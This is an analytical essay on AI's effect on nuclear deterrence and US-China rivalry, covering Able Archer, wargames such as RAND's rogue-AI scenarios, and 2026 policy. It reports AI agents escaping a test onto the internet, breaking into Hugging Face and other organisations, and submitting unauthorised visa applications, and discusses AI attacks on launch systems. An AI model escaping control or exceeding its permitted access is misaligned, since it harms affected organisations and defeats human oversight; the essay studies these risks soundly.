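From 7 to 11 November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which its headquarters rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. In the scenario, Soviet troops had crossed into West Germany on 4 November. Soviet planners had reason to be wary of exercises, since they had used one as cover for sending troops into Czechoslovakia in 1968. During Able Archer the Soviet Union put its air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. On 9 November, American photographs showed fully armed fighters on air defence alert in East Germany, according to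 Nukewatch's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*.

Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US air forces in Europe, saw the Soviet alert and advised against raising American readiness. If he had advised raising it, the Soviets would have seen American forces preparing for war during an exercise they already distrusted.

American intelligence agencies said in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. Perroots disagreed, and his complaint on retiring in 1989 led the Advisory Board to investigate. The Board read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. It concluded that the Soviet fear was probably real and that the United States might unintentionally have put its relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger" in 1983. The National Security Archive (2015), a research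 organisation that fought for twelve years to have the report released, said the report showed that the war scare was real.

In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the historian Simon Miles (2020) says he thinks the world was not close to war. He traces most of the evidence for a near-miss to one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. Gordievsky recalled seeing urgent telegrams about the exercise, but nobody has produced them. In the archives of former Soviet allies, Miles found that RYAN was still a research project and nowhere near operational. Senior Soviet officials who later wrote candidly about the period did not mention Able Archer. The KGB's head of foreign intelligence thought the most dangerous episode of the decade was the shooting down of the airliner.

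Miles has the better evidence about Soviet intentions, since the Board interviewed no Soviet officials and itself recommended that someone should. His case is incomplete because the KGB's archives remain closed and its relations with allied services were sometimes mistrustful. The Soviet alert did happen, but armed fighter aircraft on air defence duty suggest nervousness more than an imminent attack. The Board was also more cautious about the exercise than many later accounts, saying that Soviet military leaders may have been seriously concerned and that the depth of their concern was hard to gauge.

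They agree that Moscow believed the United States was seeking superiority. In July 1981 Yurii Andropov, then head of the KGB and later the Soviet leader, told the chief of the East German secret police that the Americans were not willing to start a war. He thought they wanted enough military superiority to "declare checkmate against us without starting a war". This is close to what strategists now call a decisive strategic advantage. Andropov expected the Americans to use it to coerce the Soviet Union, a frightening prospect but not a reason to launch missiles at any particular time.

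The Board's advice is useful even if its account of events is wrong. It argued that the analysts of 1984 should have set out the rival explanations for Soviet behaviour and considered both how likely each was and how much harm could follow from wrongly rejecting it. Propaganda might have been the most likely explanation, but dismissing a genuine fear would have been a far more harmful mistake. The same reasoning led Americans to race against a German bomb that was not coming. In 1983 it would have justified a much smaller step, such as changing an exercise so that it looked less like an attack.

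### Could AI find the submarines?

The most secure nuclear weapons are the hardest to find, which today means missiles on submarines and trucks. Rendall and colleagues report concern that advanced AI could locate and destroy them, or build a missile defence that lets nothing through. AI might also break into the systems that carry launch orders. A state that could reliably do any of these things could threaten a nuclear rival with little fear of retaliation.

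In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon doubts that any superintelligence that obeys the laws of physics could carry out a disarming strike. An attacker would have to find and destroy every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden stockpile at nearly the same moment, using thousands of pieces of hardware that might fail.

Suppose an attacker must destroy 200 targets and has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, it has only about a 13% chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 90%, it would need a success rate of about 99.95% against each target. Cheap decoys would multiply the number of targets. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the attack's chances of success, since nobody can rehearse it under real conditions.

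Fearon thinks a perfect defence would be harder still. Missiles can change course at random, and a defender cannot predict a random choice made in secret. States can also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, partly out of concern about American missile defence. A desperate state could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities, as criminals smuggle drugs. Fearon also passes on a suggestion that, if AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, countries could put their missile submarines in lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters could not reach them.

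He recommends protecting nuclear systems from cyberattack by keeping them off outside networks and using printed tables of random codes. He admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, but suspects that nuclear weapons might not be among the five biggest problems in a world with such an AI.

Fearon also argues that vast economic growth would not give a country much power over a nuclear rival. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can outbid a stronger one. This is reassuring about conquest but less so about crises, because if an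 AI-equipped army could win every conventional battle, its opponent could compete only by raising the risk of nuclear war.

His argument is weakest on timing. He accepts that AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed against forces arranged as they are now, but he expects the threatened state to adapt. The Soviet Union had well over a decade to adapt to SDI. A state may have much less time to adapt to AI if the forecasts for 2027 are right, and nobody can redesign a submarine fleet in a year. The attacker would face delays too, because it would have to build many sensors and interceptors. Software can be deployed faster, so a cyberattack on command systems is the most likely way for an attacker to act before countermeasures are ready, at least until the defender has isolated those systems.

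The countermeasures could make a crisis more dangerous. To stop an AI from hijacking its missiles, a state could program them before launch and cut off all later contact, but then it could not redirect them. A bomb discovered in a port during a confrontation would look like the start of an attack. Rendall and colleagues think automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, although several governments have given assurances that humans will stay in control. They also warn that a secret cyberattack could disable a government's forces without its knowledge, and both sides might then enter a confrontation expecting to win.

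Fearon thinks a leader is unlikely to calmly plan a first strike just because AI has improved the odds of success. He worries more about reciprocal fear in an intense crisis or the early days of a war, when each side might strike because it fears the other is about to. A false belief that AI can disarm a rival would be enough to create this danger, as it would be for preventive attack.

### Is the wait more dangerous than the arrival?

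Sarah Kreps thinks the uncertain period before AGI is more dangerous than its arrival, and she cites the early nuclear age as a precedent. Between 1945 and 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

The faster development Kreps suggests would help only if governments could track it. Rivals could make this possible without opening their laboratories, by publishing test results and letting others observe how much computing power and energy they use. Once AGI arrived, it might also calm crises, because governments could use it to simulate how an adversary would interpret a blockade or a troop movement before ordering one. Kreps acknowledges that such a system could still make errors, which could cause escalation if leaders trusted it too much.

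Shortening a dangerous period reduces the total risk of war only if the annual risk doesn't rise too much. If the risk is 1% a year for twenty years, the total is about 18%. Compressing the same progress into three years lowers that total only if the annual risk stays below about 6.5%. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who also contributed to the volume, expects faster progress to raise the annual risk considerably. Competitors in a hurry cut corners on safety and security, and a state that believes its rival is close to neutralising its deterrent may feel it has to strike first.

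Kreps's case also depends on rivals being open about their progress, and they may not choose to be. She recognises that a state that reveals its progress could be at a disadvantage if its rival does not. She assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it is much closer, as many forecasters now believe, the ambiguous period may be short whatever governments do, but they will have less time to agree on what to disclose.

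The history of SDI supports what she says about openness more than what she says about speed. Moscow's uncertainty about the programme faded without any American breakthrough, because Soviet experts worked out what the technology could do and how to defeat it. Velikhov also led a public study group that worked closely with American scientists and published its conclusions in both countries. Outside experts could judge SDI from the physics of lasers and rockets, but much of the best evidence about AI is inside the companies, as METR's redacted report on Anthropic showed.

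## What do officials choose in simulated AI breakthroughs?

In tabletop exercises, officials' advice tends to depend on what they think an AI breakthrough would do. Players who believe the first state to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommend more aggressive action, while those who worry more about safety are more willing to give up some of their country's lead for an agreement with its rival. When the threat is an AI that nobody controls, American players want China's help.

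RAND has run hundreds of these exercises, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. It uses a method called "The Day After". RAND researchers had applied the method to nuclear proliferation before they ran six exercises on information warfare in 1995, according to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*.

A typical session lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 players. They usually act as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president on national security, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. They discuss options supposedly prepared by their staffs and recommend one to the president. In a second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they advise again. Girven, who works on the series at RAND, counted 52 sessions in about a year, using nine scenarios.

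### A Chinese moonshot and an American claim

Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times, is the scenario closest to a race for a decisive breakthrough. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes its two turns. In the first, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

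Players had to judge whether China's deadline was realistic and whether the company's claim was true. The company wanted government help, so it had a reason to exaggerate, as missile manufacturers did in the 1950s. Players wanted the government to be able to check such claims for itself.

Many players were willing to help American companies speed up. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving AI laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data.

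Players disagreed more about measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more likely or more dangerous. How seriously they considered these measures depended on whether they thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage. Those who thought so wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Players also disagreed about how much time they had, partly because they defined AGI differently.

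Players also disagreed about safety. Those who thought falling behind China was a greater danger than any threat to humanity wanted to slow China's progress or speed up America's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage in return for an understanding with China.

This fits the theory of preventive attack, but the exercise can't show that the belief caused the advice. Players who already wanted to be tough on China might have found a first-mover advantage easier to believe. To test whether the belief affects the advice, researchers could tell half the groups that the advantage would last and the other half that a rival would catch up within six months, then compare their recommendations. Also, a player might take a risky option seriously and still reject it.

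*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar biological weapons. Players had to decide whether AI had transformed the biological threat or only made an existing one worse. They also debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people trying to misuse them. The capability they most wanted was better surveillance for new diseases, which would be useful whoever won the race.

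RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers 26 games played between April 2025 and May 2026. In almost all of them, players warned that AGI could displace workers faster than retraining or unemployment systems could respond. They found no easy choice between adopting AI quickly to keep up with China, which could worsen unrest at home, and slowing down, which could make the country lose economic and geopolitical ground.

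### When nobody controls the attacker

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a simulated crisis, the first in spring 2025. In the scenario, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones and robots and disrupts water and power across the United States. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, investigators establish that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and are taking over factories, and their goals are unknown.

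In the first turn, players' advice depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also deter or prevent a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the AI could spread. They recognised that the United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time.

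The same people discussed the same attack and changed their advice depending on who was behind it. This is better evidence about how much control matters than comparing Robot Insurgency with Two Moonshots, which differ in many other ways.

It also shows how much a government could gain by waiting for better information. Suppose officials think China and a rogue AI are equally likely to be responsible. If they cooperate with a guilty China, they lose 10. If they mobilise against an innocent China, they lose 30, because they alienate the partner they need and might start a war. The expected loss is therefore 5 from cooperating at once and 15 from mobilising at once. If a week's investigation would identify the culprit and they would lose only 3 from the delay, they should wait. If they would lose 6, because more attacks were coming, they would do better to cooperate at once without knowing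 who was responsible. Players said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses and preventive measures, even disruptive ones.

Regardless of who was responsible, players wanted to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be infected, and prepare to disable dangerous robots. But they doubted that the government could shut down selected systems quickly, or that it knew which ones to shut down first.

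In all four runs, players said that dealing with a rogue AI would require international cooperation, including with China. They wanted a back channel to Beijing before any such crisis, so that the two governments would already understand the danger and know whom to call. But they didn't trust China and asked for ways to deter it and other states from exploiting the emergency. They also discussed attacking the AI directly, with options ranging from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. Many thought it might be almost impossible to respond effectively once the AI had spread widely.

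RAND has since studied loss of control in more settings. *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* covers 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026. One scenario is called Cyber Surprise, and two others involve energy in Europe and on the Korean peninsula. The researchers compiled the preparations and plans that players thought governments would need. These lists are better evidence of what officials would want in a crisis than of what they would do.

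A much smaller loss of control has already happened. According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped onto the internet during a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

### When the other side can respond

In the RAND exercises on Two Moonshots and Robot Insurgency, players give advice, a script determines what happens next, and nobody plays China. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, separate teams represent the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu. They compete to develop AI powerful enough to transform the world, and each can respond to the others' moves. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 of these games, with almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024.

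Players often used cyberattacks, especially for espionage, and the theft of AI models or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events. Companies told governments that they cared about safety but often gave it low priority internally. Teams usually split into an American bloc and a Chinese bloc. Often, several teams reached transformative AI at the same time, so no single team dominated.

When one bloc was clearly winning, the other often used military force to stop it deploying its AI. Katzke and Futerman fear this kind of desperate attack by the side that is behind, whereas Burdette and Demelash think the leader is more likely to attack. Players sometimes used force earlier, mostly over Taiwan, where many of the world's advanced chips are made. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI development but did not stop it, and they made relations less stable. If the same is true in reality,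 an attack on chip factories would only delay AI development.

Teams found it hard to cooperate, and usually managed it only when governments took control of AI companies or partnered with them. Even after agreeing to slow down, teams struggled to trust each other and often cheated. But the games that ended well almost always involved coordination between rivals.

The experience made the facilitators much more worried that an AI race could lead to direct military conflict. They also became more willing to accept China winning the race, especially under an agreement that protected the autonomy of Western states. They came to see a guarantee of autonomy for both democratic and non-democratic governments as critical. Such a guarantee would address the fear of domination that Patell and Guest describe.

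The design of the game may explain part of the violence. Its creators built it around a race and wanted it to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. The game also ends soon after the transformative AI arrives, so a team that starts a war at that point doesn't have to deal with the aftermath. The account of what usually happened comes from the three senior facilitators, whom an independent expert questioned. They know the games better than anyone, but they may remember the wars more clearly than the peaceful endings.

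### Politicians against a machine

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran an exercise on 21 July 2026 with members of two House of Representatives committees. Politicians from both parties played the American government, and an AI agent called Red Kraken played the Chinese government. Its designers had trained it on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

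The scenario was a crisis over Taiwan in summer 2027, not an AI breakthrough. China had in effect quarantined the island and was preparing cyberattacks to slow the movement of American forces. Each side had a limited number of tokens to divide among ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and railways, and five involved newer weaknesses, including AI software that plans deliveries. A side won a target by placing three more tokens there than its opponent.

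In the first round, the politicians spread their defences widely, and the agent concentrated on West Coast ports, disrupting them for three to five days. In the second round, they protected the main transport hubs, so the agent also attacked the software and services that shipping companies use. In the third round, it corrupted the data planners used to forecast demand and schedule cargo.

The rules probably helped the attacker. Suppose each side has 30 tokens. A defender who spreads them evenly across the ten targets puts three on each, and an attacker who can see this wins five targets by putting six on each. The politicians' losses are therefore weak evidence that they chose badly, although real defenders often have to protect more places than an attacker needs to hit.

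CSIS considers the agent an effective imitation of Beijing. The agent may well reproduce the methods of past Chinese hackers, but no one knows whether it would make the same decisions as Chinese leaders in a crisis they have never faced. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a wargame in which AI players represented two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute, and argues that nobody yet knows why AI players escalate. So if an AI that represents Beijing becomes more aggressive, the cause could be Chinese doctrine, the wording of its instructions or something in its training unrelated to China.

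The US Army has rehearsed a cyber war in which AI may act faster than people can. According to Breaking Defense, executives from 14 technology companies joined the military's Cyber Command in an exercise set in 2027. An adversary used AI to attack American military networks repeatedly, and kept adapting its attacks to the Army's defences. Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's principal adviser on cybersecurity, asked afterwards whether human involvement should depend on the situation, and suggested that commanders might accept more risk during a conflict than in peacetime. The argument for leaving decisions to machines in a cyberattack was that people might be too slow. The same argument makes launch on warning attractive for nuclear weapons.

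China also attacks American AI in one RAND scenario, as part of a campaign to destabilise the United States. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games played between June 2025 and April 2026. China first spreads propaganda that exploits Americans' anger about AI's safety and the jobs lost to it, then physically attacks AI infrastructure. Players struggled to work out who was responsible and choose a useful response in time. A rival that expected such confusion would be more tempted to commit sabotage.

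### Governments, companies and the public

European officials faced a different problem, because their own government had paid for the dangerous AI. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials acting as cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional, publicly backed model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download, so pressuring the company behind FlowGPT would no longer solve the problem.

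The officials were reluctant to act against a national champion, because doing so meant admitting a failure and damaging a strategic asset. They had no independent way to judge how dangerous the model was, so they had to rely on its developer. They debated whether to share intelligence about the threat only with trusted allies or more widely, including with potential adversaries. They also spent time discussing whether they were in a national crisis, because they had no agreed definition of one.

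Players in two of the Robot Insurgency runs at first wanted to prevent a public panic that could interfere with their plans. Once they knew a rogue AI was responsible, they considered asking the public for help but could not agree on what people should do. Some thought civilians might destroy dangerous robots, while others feared civilians would wreck machines the country needed. Because the players only imagined how the public would behave, the exercise can show that officials expect panic but not whether that expectation is correct.

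Axios reported in October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were also privately working through scenarios for a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe (republished by Ya Libnan as *AI companies plot “the day after”*, 2026). The executives thought a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water was the most likely cause. Many industry insiders told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months. OpenAI confirmed that it runs preparedness exercises but said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

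The companies' planning focuses on educating members of Congress, because executives want to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster. Their planners assumed that Democrats would quickly try to shut down AI but would struggle, partly because the economy now depends so heavily on building AI infrastructure and partly because people can already download many capable models. The companies would lose from a shutdown, so they may be too quick to conclude that it wouldn't work.

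### How far can the exercises be trusted?

| Exercise | Runs | Players per run | Who or what played the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | 10–16 in the standard format | A script |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 11–14 | A script |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | About 12 | A script |
| Intelligence Rising | 43 | Varied | Other players |
| European exercises | 3 | 15–20 | A script |
| Red Kraken | 1 | A group of House members | An AI agent |

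Only 17 of the 50 people who took part in Robot Insurgency were current or former members of the US government, and 11 of those were in a single run. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In one run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. The officials had probably thought about AGI more than most of their colleagues, because RAND looked for people who had worked on AI policy or shown an interest in it, and for those whose agencies AGI might affect.

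The small number of runs also limits what anyone can conclude. All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted to cooperate with China against the rogue AI, but if only half of all such groups would want this, four in a row would still do so one time in 16. Even if every group would want to cooperate, that might be because the scenario gave them an enemy that threatened everyone and could not negotiate.

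Players in these exercises can hardly ignore the breakthrough, because before they arrive someone has already noticed it, told the National Security Council and called a meeting. A real government could give early reports of AGI as little priority as Stalin gave his spies' reports on the American bomb before Hiroshima. The European officials who spent time debating whether they faced a crisis came closest to such indifference.

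The players also face no real consequences. The exercise ends after two hours, and a participant who recommends a dangerous measure will not have to justify a war to voters or lose anyone in it. This could make players too bold, or too cautious if they want to seem responsible in front of their peers. Most players also act as advisers, so the exercises can miss how a leader's choice would differ from the advice. In 1963, for example, Kennedy was more eager to attack China than the Joint Chiefs were.

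The exercises are weakest as evidence of how the Chinese government would behave. In Intelligence Rising, China was generally more consistent than the United States in trying to reduce risks, but that shows how players imagine the Chinese government, which may not be how it acts. The facilitators noticed that even Americans had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other, and playing a member of China's Politburo is presumably harder.

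Girven says RAND runs the exercises for preparedness rather than prediction, and they are more useful for that. They show which facts officials would look for and fail to find. Both American and European players wanted their governments to be able to judge an AI's capabilities without relying on the company that built it. Officials can act on that finding even if real leaders would choose differently from the players.

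Researchers could learn more about what governments would choose by giving groups of American and Chinese officials the same scenario and varying one fact at random. Half the groups would learn that the new AI obeys its owner completely, and the other half that its owner is losing control of it.

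## How have Washington and Beijing behaved so far?

American officials often describe AI as a race with China. A government can compete over AI as it does over cars or telephone networks, hoping for a bigger industry and a better army over many years. Or it can try to reach superintelligence first because it expects the winner to dominate everyone else. A government trying to reach superintelligence first would probably commit its own money and authority, deny its rival anything useful, and accept serious risks to finish sooner. Washington has done some of this, though inconsistently, and Beijing seems to have done less.

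### What Washington has done

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues cite this as evidence that the idea of a race has taken hold in the United States. But private companies still develop America's most advanced AI and the government mostly encourages them, whereas the government owned the Manhattan Project and decided what it built.

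The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, whose title began "Winning the Race", encouraged the AI industry. It aimed to remove regulations, speed up the construction of data centres and power plants, and sell American AI to allies. The administration might have chosen these aims because it expected superintelligence soon, or simply because it wanted a large AI industry.

Export controls are stronger evidence of a race to superintelligence. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Concern about AGI was part of the reason, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, and it grew after ChatGPT appeared the following month. Three ideas became popular in Washington: AGI was near, it would arrive suddenly, and its first owner would gain lasting dominance. Anyone who believed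 all three would see great value in slowing China down by even a year or two, and chips were the easiest thing to withhold.

President Trump relaxed this policy by allowing China to buy, under licence, Nvidia's H200, a chip one tier below the company's best. If he were convinced that a decisive breakthrough was a year or two away, he would be very unlikely to sell China the means to achieve it. The sales make more sense in a long commercial contest, because they earn money and may keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers.

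In November 2026 the Commerce Department also restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in data centres outside China. The companies had been renting the best of these chips in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters need a licence if a data centre anywhere will give Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H100 or H200 chips provide. AI companies train their leading models on tens of thousands of such chips, so a Chinese company can stay under the limit and rent enough for ordinary business, but not enough to train a leading model at one site. It could still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres.

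Domestic politics may have motivated the rule as much as fear of Chinese AI did. According to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), the department was trying to show that it was cracking down after reports that it had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips to China.

The American military has also been adopting AI. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, Transformer reports. On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgement and skills in the armed forces, but Congress has not passed them. None of this requires a belief in superintelligence, since armies that expect only modest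 progress in AI also want better drones.

### Who promoted the idea of a race?

*When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 paper, argues that technology companies used the story of a race with China to get what they wanted from Washington. Its co-authors include Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and the journalist who wrote Transformer's article.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, was an early example. In 2018 senators questioned him about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned them that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Leopold Aschenbrenner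 called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power plants to beat China, and shortly afterwards started a fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. The fund now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

People have used the idea of an AI race to argue for different policies. Zuckerberg wanted less regulation, Wang wanted more military spending, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted tighter export controls. Biden's officials used it to justify restricting chips, and Trump's used it to justify deregulation. Officials who accept that they are in a race therefore still have to decide how to respond.

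Some of the people who spread the idea of a decisive lead were afraid of AI and were not selling it, so the companies' interests are not the whole explanation. Export controls cost Nvidia sales, and several of the people who designed them came from research institutes. One of them, Jason Matheny, had studied threats to human survival at Oxford. The foundation Open Philanthropy funded some of these institutes out of concern about global catastrophes. (The foundation, since renamed, is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.)

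A claim isn't false just because a company profits from it. The Air Force also gained from the claim of a missile gap, but analysts could disprove it only by finding out what the Soviet Union had built.

### What Beijing has done

In 2017 China's State Council set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, and American talk of a race began then. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its adversaries. Chinese companies have also worked to get American chips. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides them with computing power, is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China in breach of American controls, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026).

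Washington and Beijing are competing over AI, but the evidence that China is racing to superintelligence is much weaker. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on doing so.

China's response to the H200 fits their view. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of the chips because it was trying to build its own chip industry. He thought that industry was probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right on both points, Beijing is preparing for a long contest, since a government that expected the race to end in 2028 would take every good chip it could get. But Bessent had a reason to play down sales that his administration had approved, and rented or smuggled chips must have met some of the Chinese demand.

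Estimates of Chinese spending need similar care. Wang once told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. He was seeking military contracts, and the claim helped to justify them. Even an accurate total would not show whether China was trying to build superintelligence, because governments also buy AI for factories, hospitals and street cameras.

In public, President Xi Jinping has presented China as a partner to poorer countries. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, he urged governments to use open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, and called AI development a "symphony of international cooperation". He later proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). This openness may suggest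 that Beijing doesn't see AI as the key to dominance, since a government that did would probably keep its best models secret. But giving models away also suits the country in second place, because it takes customers from the leader.

Xi has warned about AI more directly than Trump has. In June 2026 he spoke of the danger of a "loss of control", and in July he said countries must work together to always keep AI under human control. Beijing has nonetheless rejected calls for slower development. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment says in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* that Beijing sees these calls as an American attempt to assert technological dominance. Xi can consistently warn about AI and oppose a slowdown, because if both countries slowed down equally, China would stay behind for longer.

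### The summer incidents and the calls to slow down

METR found that about 700 OpenAI agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. Between May and August, Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

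The companies reacted first. On 12 September Amodei called on the industry to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow the development of the most advanced AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. But Amodei also wanted the United States and its partners "to keep democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible", reasoning that a country with a comfortable lead has time to be careful. To Beijing, this was a slowdown that depended on China staying behind. Two days later China's foreign ministry said that "narratives of threat" served only to disrupt the global governance of AI.

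On the same day, Trump dismissed the warnings as a "sick conspiracy" and said that only China was happy about it. House Speaker Mike Johnson had just said that hurried regulation would make America lose the race to China. Senator Ted Cruz said that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American. Chinese officials and American politicians each thought a slowdown would help the other country.

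Trump's administration responded to the incidents in a limited way. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which he called "morally binding". On 4 October he created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President Vance and Hegseth. It has 120 days to report on the risks of AI, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. It will also consider whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches to the government.

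Clayton has treated the break-ins mainly as a matter of corporate responsibility. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of AI that hacks into websites. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, players who learned that nobody controlled the attacking AI wanted immediate help from China. The real incidents were small, and investigators could trace them to a known company, so Washington did not need Beijing's help. Democratic Representatives Lori Trahan and Josh Gottheimer questioned whether the task force would produce anything enforceable or lasting.

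### Has the US–China dialogue achieved anything?

After Trump visited Beijing in May, the Chinese government said the two countries had agreed to hold talks on AI, but the White House did not confirm it. China's commerce ministry said the first talks took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). On 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

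China confirmed both the next day, in a text almost identical to the American one. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two side by side. The main difference is the name, "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in the American version and "AI Dialogue" in the Chinese one. Participants in RAND's exercises had asked for a line to Beijing to be set up before a crisis, and this would be a start. How useful it is will depend on what the two governments count as an incident and whether they report their own incidents.

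In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command of them. He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings, but said nobody should have illusions about the countries' differences, according to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026).

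Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. This was the most specific commitment of the year, but no written statement from the talks included it, as VOA notes. Chinese state media reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

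Even if both leaders meant what Bessent described, either side could easily comply with the wording of the understanding while defeating its purpose. It does not define a major action, and a person who approves whatever the software suggests would still count as involved. Liao warns that without clear limits on which decisions belong to humans, commanders under the pressure of war could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. The understanding does at least address the fear that an AI might start a war by itself, and neither side has to give up any lead in AI to follow it.

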